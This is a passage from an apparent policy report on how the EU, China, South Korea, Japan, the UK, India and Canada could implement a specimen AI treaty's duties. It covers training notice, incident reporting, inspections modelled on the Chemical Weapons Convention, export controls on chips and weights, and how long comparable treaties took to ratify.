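South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets out its safety duties for what the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* calls high-performance AI. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

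The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The drafts set it at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and added further risk criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

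The Act does not fully impose either of the specimen agreement's duties. It does not require notice before training starts, and it sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. The ministry could add detail on incidents in its own notices, but a decree or notice cannot create a duty that the Act does not provide for. The National Assembly would therefore have to amend the Act to require advance notice of training.

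The penalties are also very small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists defying a corrective order and refusing a government inspection among the grounds for a fine. The ministry cannot fine a developer for breaching the safety duties until it has ordered the developer to comply and the developer has ignored the order. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, the ministry is also deferring fines and investigations for at least a year, except in exceptional cases. A treaty partner would probably want the Assembly to raise the maximum fine before regarding these duties as enforceable.

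### China: filing a service, not a training run

China's amendments to its Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes 14 articles of changes, which add a provision on AI, raise fines and extend the law's reach abroad. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, under the new Article 20 the state supports AI research, key technologies such as algorithms, and infrastructure. The state also promises to improve ethical rules and risk monitoring. These are all tasks for the state, so the article does not require developers to do anything.

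The higher fines matter more. DLA Piper's *China Amendments to Cybersecurity Law Effective 1 January 2026* (2025) puts the new maximum for breaches of general security duties at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million yuan for others. But the amendments did not change what network operators must do, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

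China's AI-specific rules come from the Cyberspace Administration and cover services offered to the public. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details of them within ten working days of starting the service. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could do so have also needed a security assessment, and in practice the regulator expects them to register the model before launch. Neither rule has a compute threshold, so a developer could train the largest model in China and file nothing until it wanted to release it. The fine for failing to file an algorithm is at most 100,000 yuan, but the regulator can also suspend the service, which is a much stronger reason to comply.

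China's deadlines for reporting incidents are the shortest considered here. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The measures probably cover the theft of a model's weights but probably not a case where a model helped someone plan a biological attack, because that would not harm a network or data.

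The government says it wants to fill these gaps. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs, 2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised at a press conference on 3 November 2026 to speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law. Wang said the government would push developers and operators to disclose risks promptly and to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Officials would also review the rules periodically and change any that were no longer suitable.

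This is weaker evidence of an early law than it sounds. The agency had already promised on 31 July to speed up an "AI Law", according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 4 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national AI statute. The planning agency also does not control the legislature's agenda. The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan schedules 34 bills for review, none of them on AI. It lists AI only among preparatory projects, which the committee will take up "as circumstances require". The committee's leaders approved that plan in December 2025, so the 2027 plan may soon be a better guide.

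Even a modest change to a law can take years. The Cyberspace Administration published its first draft of the Cybersecurity Law amendments in September 2022. The Standing Committee reviewed them only twice, finishing on 28 October 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Beijing could carry out the specimen agreement sooner through a State Council regulation.

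### Japan, the United Kingdom, India and Canada

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, the prime minister leads an AI strategy headquarters and companies are to cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance or advice. The Act has no compute threshold, reporting deadline or penalty. It may work reasonably well with large Japanese companies, which usually want good relations with their ministries, but officials would have little leverage over a foreign developer that did not reply.

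The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would have created an AI regulator, but such bills rarely pass without government support. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models through voluntary arrangements with developers. The closest thing to an incident rule is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As ministers introduced it in November 2025, it would make large data centres report significant attacks on and failures of the data centre, but not what a model does. They would have to give a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, with fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of turnover.

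In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, India's government concluded that existing laws were mostly sufficient for now and proposed a national database of AI incidents. Since 2022, companies have had six hours to report cybersecurity incidents, including attacks on AI systems, to CERT-In, the national response team. Failure to comply can bring a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000). As in China, the reporting rule would cover the theft of a model's weights better than a dangerous answer from the model.

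Canada came closest of the four to a general law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, would have required the people responsible for a "high-impact" system to notify a minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Fines for the worst offences could have reached C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Even if passed, it would not have created the notice duty, because it had no compute threshold. Only a voluntary code from 2023 for developers of generative AI remains.

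| Jurisdiction | Nearest existing rules | Authority | Compute threshold | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Needed for both duties in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Commission (AI Office) | 10²⁵ | Notice: two weeks. Incidents: "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Amendment to the AI Act |
| China | Cybersecurity Law, filing and incident rules | Cyberspace Administration | None | Cyber incidents: one or four hours | 10 million yuan | State Council regulation or a law |
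| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | 10²⁶, plus risk criteria | None in the Act | 30 million won | Amendment to the Act |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | AI strategy headquarters | None | None | None | New Act |
| United Kingdom | No AI statute | None for frontier AI | None | None for AI incidents | None | New Act |
| India | Cyber incident directions | CERT-In | None | Cyber incidents: six hours | One year in prison or 10 million rupees | New Act |
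| Canada | Voluntary code | None for frontier AI | None | None for AI incidents | None | New Act |

### A treaty body lowers the threshold tenfold

Suppose all seven have joined the specimen agreement, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and have passed the laws they need. On 1 March 2027, the agreement's conference of parties lowers the threshold to 10²⁴.

The change would bring in much smaller developers. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, might perform 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. At that rate it would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ operations but only 29 days to reach 10²⁴, which a start-up or a well-funded university could do.

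In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold in Article 51 by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislation gives it. Under Article 97, it first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If the Commission adopted the act on 1 June 2027, the new threshold would take effect in early September, or in December after an extension. It can take effect sooner if both institutions say they will not object.

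The Commission may change the threshold only when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because better algorithms or hardware have made it outdated. A treaty body's vote would not meet this condition on its own, although the evidence behind the vote might. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a tenfold cut in the threshold would match a little over two years of progress, so the Commission could probably justify it.

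Lowering the number in Article 51 would also subject the start-up to the rules on evaluation, risk reduction and cybersecurity, which apply to every model above the threshold. Read literally, Article 52 would give the developers of every existing model between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ the same two weeks to notify, and many would presumably ask for an exception. The EU could avoid this by creating a separate, lower threshold for notice alone, but it would need to amend the Act. The 2026 amendments took eight months, which is fast for EU legislation. The Commission proposed them in November 2025 and the EU published them on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

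South Korea would change its presidential decree. The ministry would publish a draft for public comment, normally for at least 40 days, and the State Council would discuss it before the President signed. The comment period for the original decree ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, and the decree was due to take effect 71 days after the period opened. Officials had been preparing drafts since at least September, but changing one number should take less preparation.

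The speed in the other five would depend on laws that they have not written. The times below are rough estimates, based on the usual procedures and counted from the treaty body's vote. They assume that those laws let the government set the number and that nobody objects.

| Jurisdiction | Who changes the number | Who could stop the change | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council | 6 to 9 months |
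| China | Cyberspace Administration, perhaps with other ministries | State Council | Weeks to 3 months |
| South Korea | President, by decree | National Assembly, by passing a law | 2 to 4 months |
| Japan | Cabinet or a ministry, by order | Diet, by passing a law | 2 to 4 months |
| United Kingdom | A minister, by regulations | Either House | 1 to 3 months |
| India | Government, by notification | Both Houses acting together | Days to weeks |
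| Canada | Cabinet, by regulation | Parliament, by passing a law | 6 months or more |

Canada is slow mainly because the government normally publishes draft regulations for comment, with an analysis of their costs, before the cabinet makes the final version. The government can skip this step in an emergency. Britain could be quicker or slower than the time given in the table, depending on whether Parliament had required both Houses to approve each change or only allowed them to reject it.

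For several months the same training run would need a notice in Bengaluru but not in Toronto or Paris. The simplest remedy is for the treaty body to set a common starting date, say nine months after its vote. Shipping treaties work similarly. Under the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, a technical amendment normally counts as accepted after at least ten months unless enough parties object, and it enters into force six months later. Sixteen months would be a long wait in AI, because developers can plan, train and release a model in less time. Until the common date, Article 52 already lets the Commission designate individual models below the threshold that it considers dangerous.

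If the legislatures had instead written 10²⁵ into their statutes without delegating the power to change it, each would have to pass another law. The Japanese government might have to wait for the next ordinary session of the Diet, which opens in January, and the British government would need to find time for a bill. A common starting date would have to be at least a year away, and any parliament that voted no would put its state in breach.

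### Who should set the number

Speed is the obvious argument for delegation. A legislature that fixes a compute threshold in a statute has to guess how much compute a dangerous model will need several years later. If the threshold is too high, officials won't be notified about dangerous models, and if it is too low, they will receive hundreds of notices about harmless ones.

The democratic objection is that the threshold determines who has to obey the law, but voters cannot easily remove the officials who set it. Lowering it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ could turn a university laboratory into a regulated developer that risks fines. The objection is stronger for a treaty, because a meeting of governments makes the first decision, and a country might be outvoted there.

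The usual reply is that parliament keeps control because it can set conditions on the power and take it back. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission holds its power over the threshold for five years at a time, and either the Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any point. In Britain, either House can reject most regulations.

These vetoes are of limited use. The European Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, not just of those voting. The House of Commons last rejected an ordinary regulation in 1979. A treaty weakens the veto further because the government has already agreed to the new figure abroad by the time the regulation reaches parliament, so rejecting it would break an international promise. Parliaments therefore have to exert any real influence before the treaty body votes, for example through a rule that a minister must explain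 the proposed figure to a committee and wait for its reply.

Parliaments could also delegate within limits. An Act might let a minister choose any compute threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ and require a new Act for anything outside that range. The tenfold cut would then take effect by regulation, but a second would need a vote in parliament. This seems the best compromise for the notice duty, because filling in a form is little work for a developer. Delegation is much harder to justify for penalties and for the definition of a "serious incident". Neither goes out of date as quickly as a compute threshold, and a broad definition could oblige companies to hand over their users' conversations, so legislators should settle both in the statute.

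## Admitting inspectors and controlling exports

The specimen agreement's other two duties have older precedents. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check chemical plants and military sites. Most states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA's nuclear inspectors more information and wider access. The British protocol extends reporting to research and to some imports and exports, and lets the IAEA verify the reports, according to the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide *Additional Protocol with the IAEA*.

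China, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, the UK and all the EU's member states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so each has had to pass laws that let foreign inspectors into private plants. None of these laws gives inspectors access to data centres, but someone drafting an AI inspection law could copy much from them.

### The British model

The UK has one Act for each treaty, the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* and the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000*.

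| What the law must supply | Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | A minister authorises each inspection (section 25) | A standing right wherever the protocol gives access (section 5) |
| Warrant or consent | Inspectors need neither | Inspectors need neither |
| Immunities | Much like a diplomat's (section 27) | None in the Act |
| Protection of trade secrets | Up to two years in prison for disclosure (section 32) | The same (section 6) |
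| Offence of obstruction | A fine (section 26) | A fine (sections 5 and 9) |
| National authority | The Secretary of State | The Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| The state's own sites | The Act binds the Crown (section 37) | No clause |

Under the 1996 Act, the minister's authorisation names the inspectors, describes the area they may enter, and gives them the rights of access set out in the convention. The occupier can ask to see a copy, and a police officer can use reasonable force to assist the inspection. Nobody can challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over. This is harsh on the occupier, but without it a company could use a court hearing to delay the inspection for a few days and clear the site.

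British officials do need a magistrate's warrant to enter by force and search for evidence of an offence (section 29). The distinction makes sense because such a search gathers evidence against a person, whereas an international inspection checks whether the state has kept its promise.

Inspectors' immunities would matter more for AI than for chemicals. Inspectors have immunity from arrest and prosecution, and officials may not interfere with their samples and approved equipment. The disclosure offence in section 32 therefore mostly deters British officials. An inspector who leaked a company's secrets could not face trial in Britain unless the OPCW waived the immunity.

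Sections 22 and 23 let a minister require anyone to hand over information the UK needs for its declarations to the OPCW, and make regulations that oblige whole groups of people to identify themselves. The government would need the second power for AI too, since it may not know who runs large clusters of chips. The national authority, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

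Section 37 applies the Act to the Crown (the state). British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless it clearly provides otherwise, so without this section inspectors would have no statutory right to enter a government laboratory. A court cannot convict the Crown, but it can declare the Crown's conduct unlawful, and individual officials can be prosecuted. Two of the OPCW's five inspections in the UK in 2025 took place at Porton Down, the defence ministry's laboratory.

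The 2000 Act, by contrast, overrides duties of secrecy, so an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement may volunteer information that the UK must give the IAEA. An AI law would need something similar, because developers commonly make staff sign such agreements. The Act also limits inspectors to the techniques in the protocol, plus any new ones that a minister approves by order. An AI inspectorate would probably invent new techniques every year, and under a similar clause it would need a minister to approve each one.

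The Crown clause is probably missing because the UK promised so little. ONR says that, as a nuclear-armed state, the UK accepted only measures that would help the IAEA to detect undeclared activities in states without nuclear weapons, or improve safeguards at the British facilities open to inspection. States with leading AI programmes might well ask for similar treatment.

Parliament has reused this drafting before. The entry clause in the 1996 Act is nearly the same as the one in the *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*, which covers inspections of conventional forces in Europe. A competent drafter would need a few weeks to write a data-centre version, and most of the delay would come from arguments over what inspectors may look at.

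### China, Japan, South Korea and India

China used a State Council regulation, rather than a law, to control these chemicals. The Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals, from December 1995, sort chemicals into four categories, require licences and reports, and set fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for unlicensed production. They leave international inspections largely to more detailed ministry rules, and an office in the industry ministry acts as the national authority. Hong Kong has its own ordinance. The 1995 regulations weaken the argument that China would need a law before it could admit inspectors to data centres. However, they predate the Legislation Law, which reserves matters of state sovereignty for statutes.

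Japan's Diet passed its chemical weapons law on 30 March 1995, ten days after a religious sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Under the law, international inspectors may enter sites, question people and take samples, with Japanese officials present. South Korea passed its Act in 1996 and extended it to biological weapons ten years later. The South Korean trade and industry ministry administers the Act.

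India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act 2000 is closer to Britain's, with a national authority, immunities for inspectors and penalties for obstruction. But the government did not bring it into force until July 2005, nine years after India ratified the convention. Inspectors had been visiting India's declared weapons sites since the late 1990s. A government can open its own sites by giving orders, so the statute matters mainly for private companies.

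These states did not all accept the same nuclear inspections. Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons, accepted the full Additional Protocol. China's version is much narrower and mostly covers its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons, while India's is largely limited to reporting exports.

South Korea's experience suggests that the fuller version works. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The IAEA had not found this through its ordinary inspections. The prospect of wider access and a duty to declare research probably prompted the admission.

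### What the OPCW's figures measure

The OPCW publishes the best data on whether states pass such laws. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) shows that 166 of the convention's 193 parties had reported some implementing legislation by 31 July 2025, and that 130 (67 per cent of all parties) had laws covering every "initial measure". Every party except Somalia had a national authority.

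The figure of 130 covers only the initial measures, which are the minimum for a state with no declarable chemical industry. They include prohibitions, penalties and controls on chemicals, but not access for inspectors. The OPCW counts access separately. On that count, 118 parties reported a law and another 12 reported a partial one, up from 95 and 2 in 2013. Some of the rest have no plants to inspect, so the gap is less serious than it looks. However, all these figures come from states' own reports. Only 136 states replied in 2025, and the OPCW generally kept the old answers for the others.

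The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. Of the 200 inspections in 2025, 130 were at ordinary chemical plants that make none of the listed chemicals in declarable amounts. Under the convention, the state gets at least 120 hours' notice of these inspections, and the inspectors normally stay no more than 24 hours. They compare the plant with what the state has declared, and sometimes take samples.

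SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, ranks the convention among the most successful disarmament treaties, and the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023 supports that. The OPCW has made 227 inspections in the UK since 1997, and all five in 2025 ended without unresolved issues. These records show that companies can accept routine inspections for decades. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors would find something a state had hidden, because routine inspections cover sites the state has declared.

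The convention deals with hidden sites separately, through challenge inspections. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No party had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none appears to have done so since. The British clauses on challenge inspections have therefore apparently never been used for a real one.

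No government has requested a challenge inspection, though governments do accuse each other of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. In February 2026 five European governments said their tests showed that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin. Both sides in Ukraine allege chemical attacks. In March 2026 France and others chose a milder procedure, a formal request for clarification, which OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) mentions. Governments probably avoid challenge inspections because a challenge is a public accusation, and a government that makes one and finds nothing looks foolish. Drafters of the specimen agreement should not rely on a power of this kind as their main check.

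A challenge inspection might be slow even if a government wanted one, because inspectors with a right to enter a building may still have to wait for a visa. As of May 2025, 51 parties had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 49 had either offered visas shorter than the required two years or given no usable answer.

Inspectors can lose evidence even in a short delay, as happened in Syria. In August 2025 former government experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders, which might have counted as chemical weapons, at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new authorities to keep them in place and postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. The team arrived on 27 January 2026 and found them gone. Officials reported that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and ended up in a scrapyard. This happened even though the government was broadly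 cooperating. A data centre's owner could move chips by lorry just as easily, and could delete a model's weights in minutes.

Another difference is that laboratories can find traces of nerve agents long afterwards, whereas a finished training run leaves only records, which the operator controls.

### Secrets and managed access

AI developers will object, with some justification, that a data centre holds more valuable secrets than a chemical plant. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas a rival who learns the temperature of a chemical reaction still has to build a factory. Many data centres also hold the data of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with AI.

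Chemical companies and armed forces made similar objections to the convention, and negotiators answered them with managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host state may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
- log off computers;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them.

If the state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. The Additional Protocol also lets a state protect commercial secrets, as long as the IAEA can still give credible assurance that nothing is hidden. The 2000 Act makes inspectors' rights subject to these arrangements, which gives a company some legal protection if an inspector asks for too much.

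How well this would work in a data centre depends on what the inspectors want to know. They could check a declared number of chips with every screen switched off, by counting racks, reading serial numbers and looking at power meters. They would not need access to the model weights, so the objection seems weak for this purpose.

Checking whether someone has trained a model above the compute threshold is much harder. An inspector can still examine a chemical plant's reactors after its computers are logged off, but would lose access to most of the evidence at a data centre. Researchers have proposed devices that would record how much computing a chip does without revealing the data, similar to a test that reports only whether a listed chemical is present. Until governments agree on a device of this kind, they will have to choose between trusting the operator's logs and letting inspectors see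 more than developers want to show.

The timetable for challenge inspections is also a poor fit for AI. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice and may keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime, which may be enough to catch someone removing drums of chemicals, but they can't see a file being sent out by cable.

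Another question is whether the inspectorate itself can keep secrets. The OPCW's record is decent. One country that declared and destroyed a chemical stockpile asked for anonymity, and the organisation has called it only "a State Party" in its reports, although it is widely believed to be South Korea. But hackers also target the OPCW. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught trying to hack the organisation's wireless network, and between October 2025 and March 2026 the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails. An AI inspectorate would be at least as much of a target, so it should never hold model weights and should leave detailed logs on site.

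So the objection is a good reason to restrict what inspectors can see and take away, but not to refuse them entry. Governments could test the restrictions before signing anything. The UK ran practice challenge inspections at its own military sites while negotiators were still working on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments would learn more from a trial at a commercial data centre, with a team trying to steal secrets under cover of the inspection, than from another year of argument.

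### Export licences

The chemical convention also contains a version of the fourth duty. Parties may not export the most dangerous listed chemicals to states outside the convention, and they need assurances about how the buyer will use the less dangerous ones. These rules are fairly easy to follow because only four UN members remain outside the convention. Many more states would be outside the specimen agreement at first, including some large buyers of chips.

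All seven jurisdictions already have an export control law that reaches both goods and electronic transfers of technology.

| Jurisdiction | Main law | Who issues licences | Relevant computing controls | Who adds an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Export Control Law (2020) and dual-use regulations (2024) | Ministry of Commerce | Fast computers | Ministry of Commerce, with other departments |
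| EU | Regulation 2021/821 | National authorities | Fast computers, some advanced computing chips | Commission, by delegated act |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Act 2002 | Export Control Joint Unit | Fast computers, technology for the newest transistors | A minister, by order |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Fast computers, chipmaking equipment | Cabinet and ministry, by order |
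| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Trade and industry ministry | Fast computers | The minister, by public notice |
| India | Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act 1992 | Directorate General of Foreign Trade | Fast computers | Government, by notification |
| Canada | Export and Import Permits Act | Global Affairs Canada | Fast computers, technology for the newest transistors | Cabinet, by order |

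The entries for fast computers cover AI chips only partly. Outside China, they come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that agree on a common list of sensitive goods. The list uses a measure of computer speed based on 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that scientists use for simulations. AI training mostly uses lower precision, and some recent AI chips do very little 64-bit work. The same limit could therefore cover an AI server from 2022 but not a much better one from 2025. China's 2015 control on high-performance computers uses a similar measure. Most of these governments would need a new entry based on the arithmetic used in AI training to carry out the specimen agreement. American rules already have such an entry.

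None of the seven lists appears to name model weights. A government can still stop a particular transfer under a catch-all rule. Such rules typically require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or officials warn, that the buyer wants it for weapons of mass destruction. China has a separate catalogue of restricted technologies, to which it added algorithms for personalised recommendations in 2020, when the United States was pressing for a sale of TikTok. That catalogue would be an obvious place to list model weights.

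Adding model weights to an export control list would still leave gaps. The Wassenaar list exempts technology and software already in the public domain, and most of the national laws do too. A developer in Paris might therefore need a licence to send weights to one customer in a state outside the agreement, but not to post them online for everyone. To close this gap, governments would have to restrict publication, which would meet strong opposition from researchers and, in some countries, constitutional objections. Renting creates another gap. If a company abroad uses chips in a Korean data centre over the internet, a rule on chip exports would not normally apply, because the chips stay in Korea.

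Officials can usually add an item to an export control list without a vote in parliament. China can also impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years, with the State Council's approval. In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a change in the list. A member state can also control an unlisted item on its own for public security reasons, as the Netherlands did with chipmaking machines in 2023. Governments have relied more on such national measures since 2022, because the Wassenaar group works by consensus and Russia, as a member, can block its decisions.

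A treaty body could instead draw up the specimen agreement's list, as the chemical convention's conference does. In 2019 the conference added new nerve agents to the strictest schedule, and the change bound all parties from 7 June 2020. Five years later, according to the OPCW, 82 of the 193 parties had updated their laws or had no need to, 12 were working on it, and 99 had either not finished or not told the organisation. States can avoid this delay if their laws refer to the convention's own list. The British Act does this. It also prints a copy of the list for convenience, which a minister can update by an order that either House can annul.

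## How long approval takes, measured on treaties these states share

Only two AI approvals in these jurisdictions have a full set of dates so far. China took 113 days to approve the WAICO agreement, and the EU took 617 to approve the Council of Europe AI Convention. Two older treaties therefore serve as further evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and the Paris Agreement on climate change opened on 22 April 2016. The EU and all the states below signed the Paris Agreement on the day it opened. The Chemical Weapons Convention dates come from OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018), and the Paris dates come from the United Nations, the depositary of both treaties.

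| Party | Signed chemical treaty | Ratified it | Days | Ratified Paris Agreement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13 Jan 1993 | 25 Apr 1997 | 1,563 | 3 Sep 2016 | 134 |
| EU | Cannot join | – | – | 5 Oct 2016 | 166 |
| Germany | 13 Jan 1993 | 12 Aug 1994 | 576 | 5 Oct 2016 | 166 |
| France | 13 Jan 1993 | 2 Mar 1995 | 778 | 5 Oct 2016 | 166 |
| United Kingdom | 13 Jan 1993 | 13 May 1996 | 1,216 | 18 Nov 2016 | 210 |
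| Japan | 13 Jan 1993 | 15 Sep 1995 | 975 | 8 Nov 2016 | 200 |
| South Korea | 14 Jan 1993 | 28 Apr 1997 | 1,565 | 3 Nov 2016 | 195 |
| India | 14 Jan 1993 | 3 Sep 1996 | 1,328 | 2 Oct 2016 | 163 |
| Canada | 13 Jan 1993 | 26 Sep 1995 | 986 | 5 Oct 2016 | 166 |
| Brazil | 13 Jan 1993 | 13 Mar 1996 | 1,155 | 21 Sep 2016 | 152 |
| Russia | 13 Jan 1993 | 5 Nov 1997 | 1,757 | 7 Oct 2019 | 1,263 |

The median approval time for the eight states other than the EU, Germany and France is 1,272 days for the chemical treaty and about 180 days for the Paris Agreement.

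Only states can join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the EU's members ratified it separately. The 12 countries that were members in January 1993 took between 567 days (Spain) and 1,553 days (Luxembourg).

### Why the chemical treaty took seven times as long

The usual explanation is that the chemical treaty needed new laws. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) calls its verification measures "elaborate", and some governments would not ratify until they could carry them out. Britain ratified 40 days after its Chemical Weapons Act became law, Canada about ten weeks after its Act, and Japan less than six months after its law passed. In all three countries, preparing and passing the law took most of the time before ratification.

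That explanation doesn't fit India, which ratified four years before it had a statute, or China, which issued its regulations in December 1995 and then waited another 16 months. China seems to have been watching other governments. In a declaration reproduced in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, it called on the countries with the largest chemical arsenals to ratify without delay. It then ratified on the same day as the United States, as it later did with the Paris Agreement. These are only two cases, but they suggest that China's timetable for a serious AI treaty would depend more on the United States than on the Standing Committee's calendar.

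A deadline also helped speed up ratification. The chemical treaty was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th state ratified. Hungary did so on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. Another 22 states ratified before then, and 12 of them, including China and South Korea, did so in the last four days. States that missed the date risked having no vote when the parties elected the OPCW's first Executive Council that May.

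The Paris Agreement required much less. Each party must set a climate target and report on it, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Most governments could ratify under existing law. They also wanted the agreement in force before the American election of 8 November 2016, because a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect for it. China's Standing Committee voted to ratify on 3 September, and Xi Jinping handed over the instrument of ratification the same day.

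### How the EU ratified before its members had finished

The Paris Agreement is a mixed agreement, a type that can stall for a decade. At least 55 parties, together producing at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had to ratify it before it could enter into force. By late September 2016 enough parties had ratified, but they produced less than 55 per cent of emissions, and most EU member states had not finished their own procedures.

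On 30 September the environment ministers agreed that the EU would go ahead without waiting for the rest. The European Parliament consented on 4 October, the Council adopted its decision the same day, and the EU deposited its instrument on 5 October. The last two steps took one day, compared with 65 days for the AI Convention.

Seven member states, including Germany and France, deposited their instruments at the same time. The EU's own instrument added nothing to its members' share of emissions, so those seven supplied the extra emissions. Together with Canada and others, they took the total past the 55 per cent threshold that day, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*. The Czech Republic, the last member state to ratify, did so eleven months later.

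### Brazil and Russia

Brazil's President concludes treaties, but Congress must approve them before ratification. A presidential decree then brings the treaty into domestic law. For the Paris Agreement, the decree came almost nine months after ratification. *Declaratory Action of Constitutionality N. 39 of Brazilian Supreme Court* explains that since a 2023 ruling, a President's withdrawal from a treaty that Congress approved has no domestic effect unless Congress also approves the withdrawal.

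Russia ratifies some treaties by federal law, which both chambers of parliament must pass, and joins others by an act of the government or the President. The federal-law route can take years. Russia signed the START II nuclear arms treaty in January 1993, and the Duma, the lower house, passed the ratification law in April 2000, by 288 votes to 131 (FAS's *START II*). The Chemical Weapons Convention also needed a federal law, and legislators worried about the cost of destroying about 40,000 tonnes of weapons.

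Russia's government joined the Paris Agreement by its own decree, without a vote in the Duma, but still took almost three and a half years. A short legal procedure does not make approval quick if the government is in no hurry.

### What the numbers can say about AI

Both treaties in the table succeeded, so any average based on them understates how long approval takes. The table leaves out treaties that governments signed but never ratified, as China did with the nuclear test ban treaty. It also counts only from signature, leaving out the negotiations, which took more than a decade for the chemical treaty. Both treaties also had unusual political help, one from the end of the Cold War and the other from an approaching election.

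With those cautions, an AI treaty that requires inspections and penalties seems more likely to take three or four years than six months to approve in most of these states. A looser treaty could be approved as quickly as the Paris Agreement was, but only if governments want that. The AI Convention required no new EU law, yet the EU took almost four times as long to ratify it as the Paris Agreement.

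### Five ratifications or all of them

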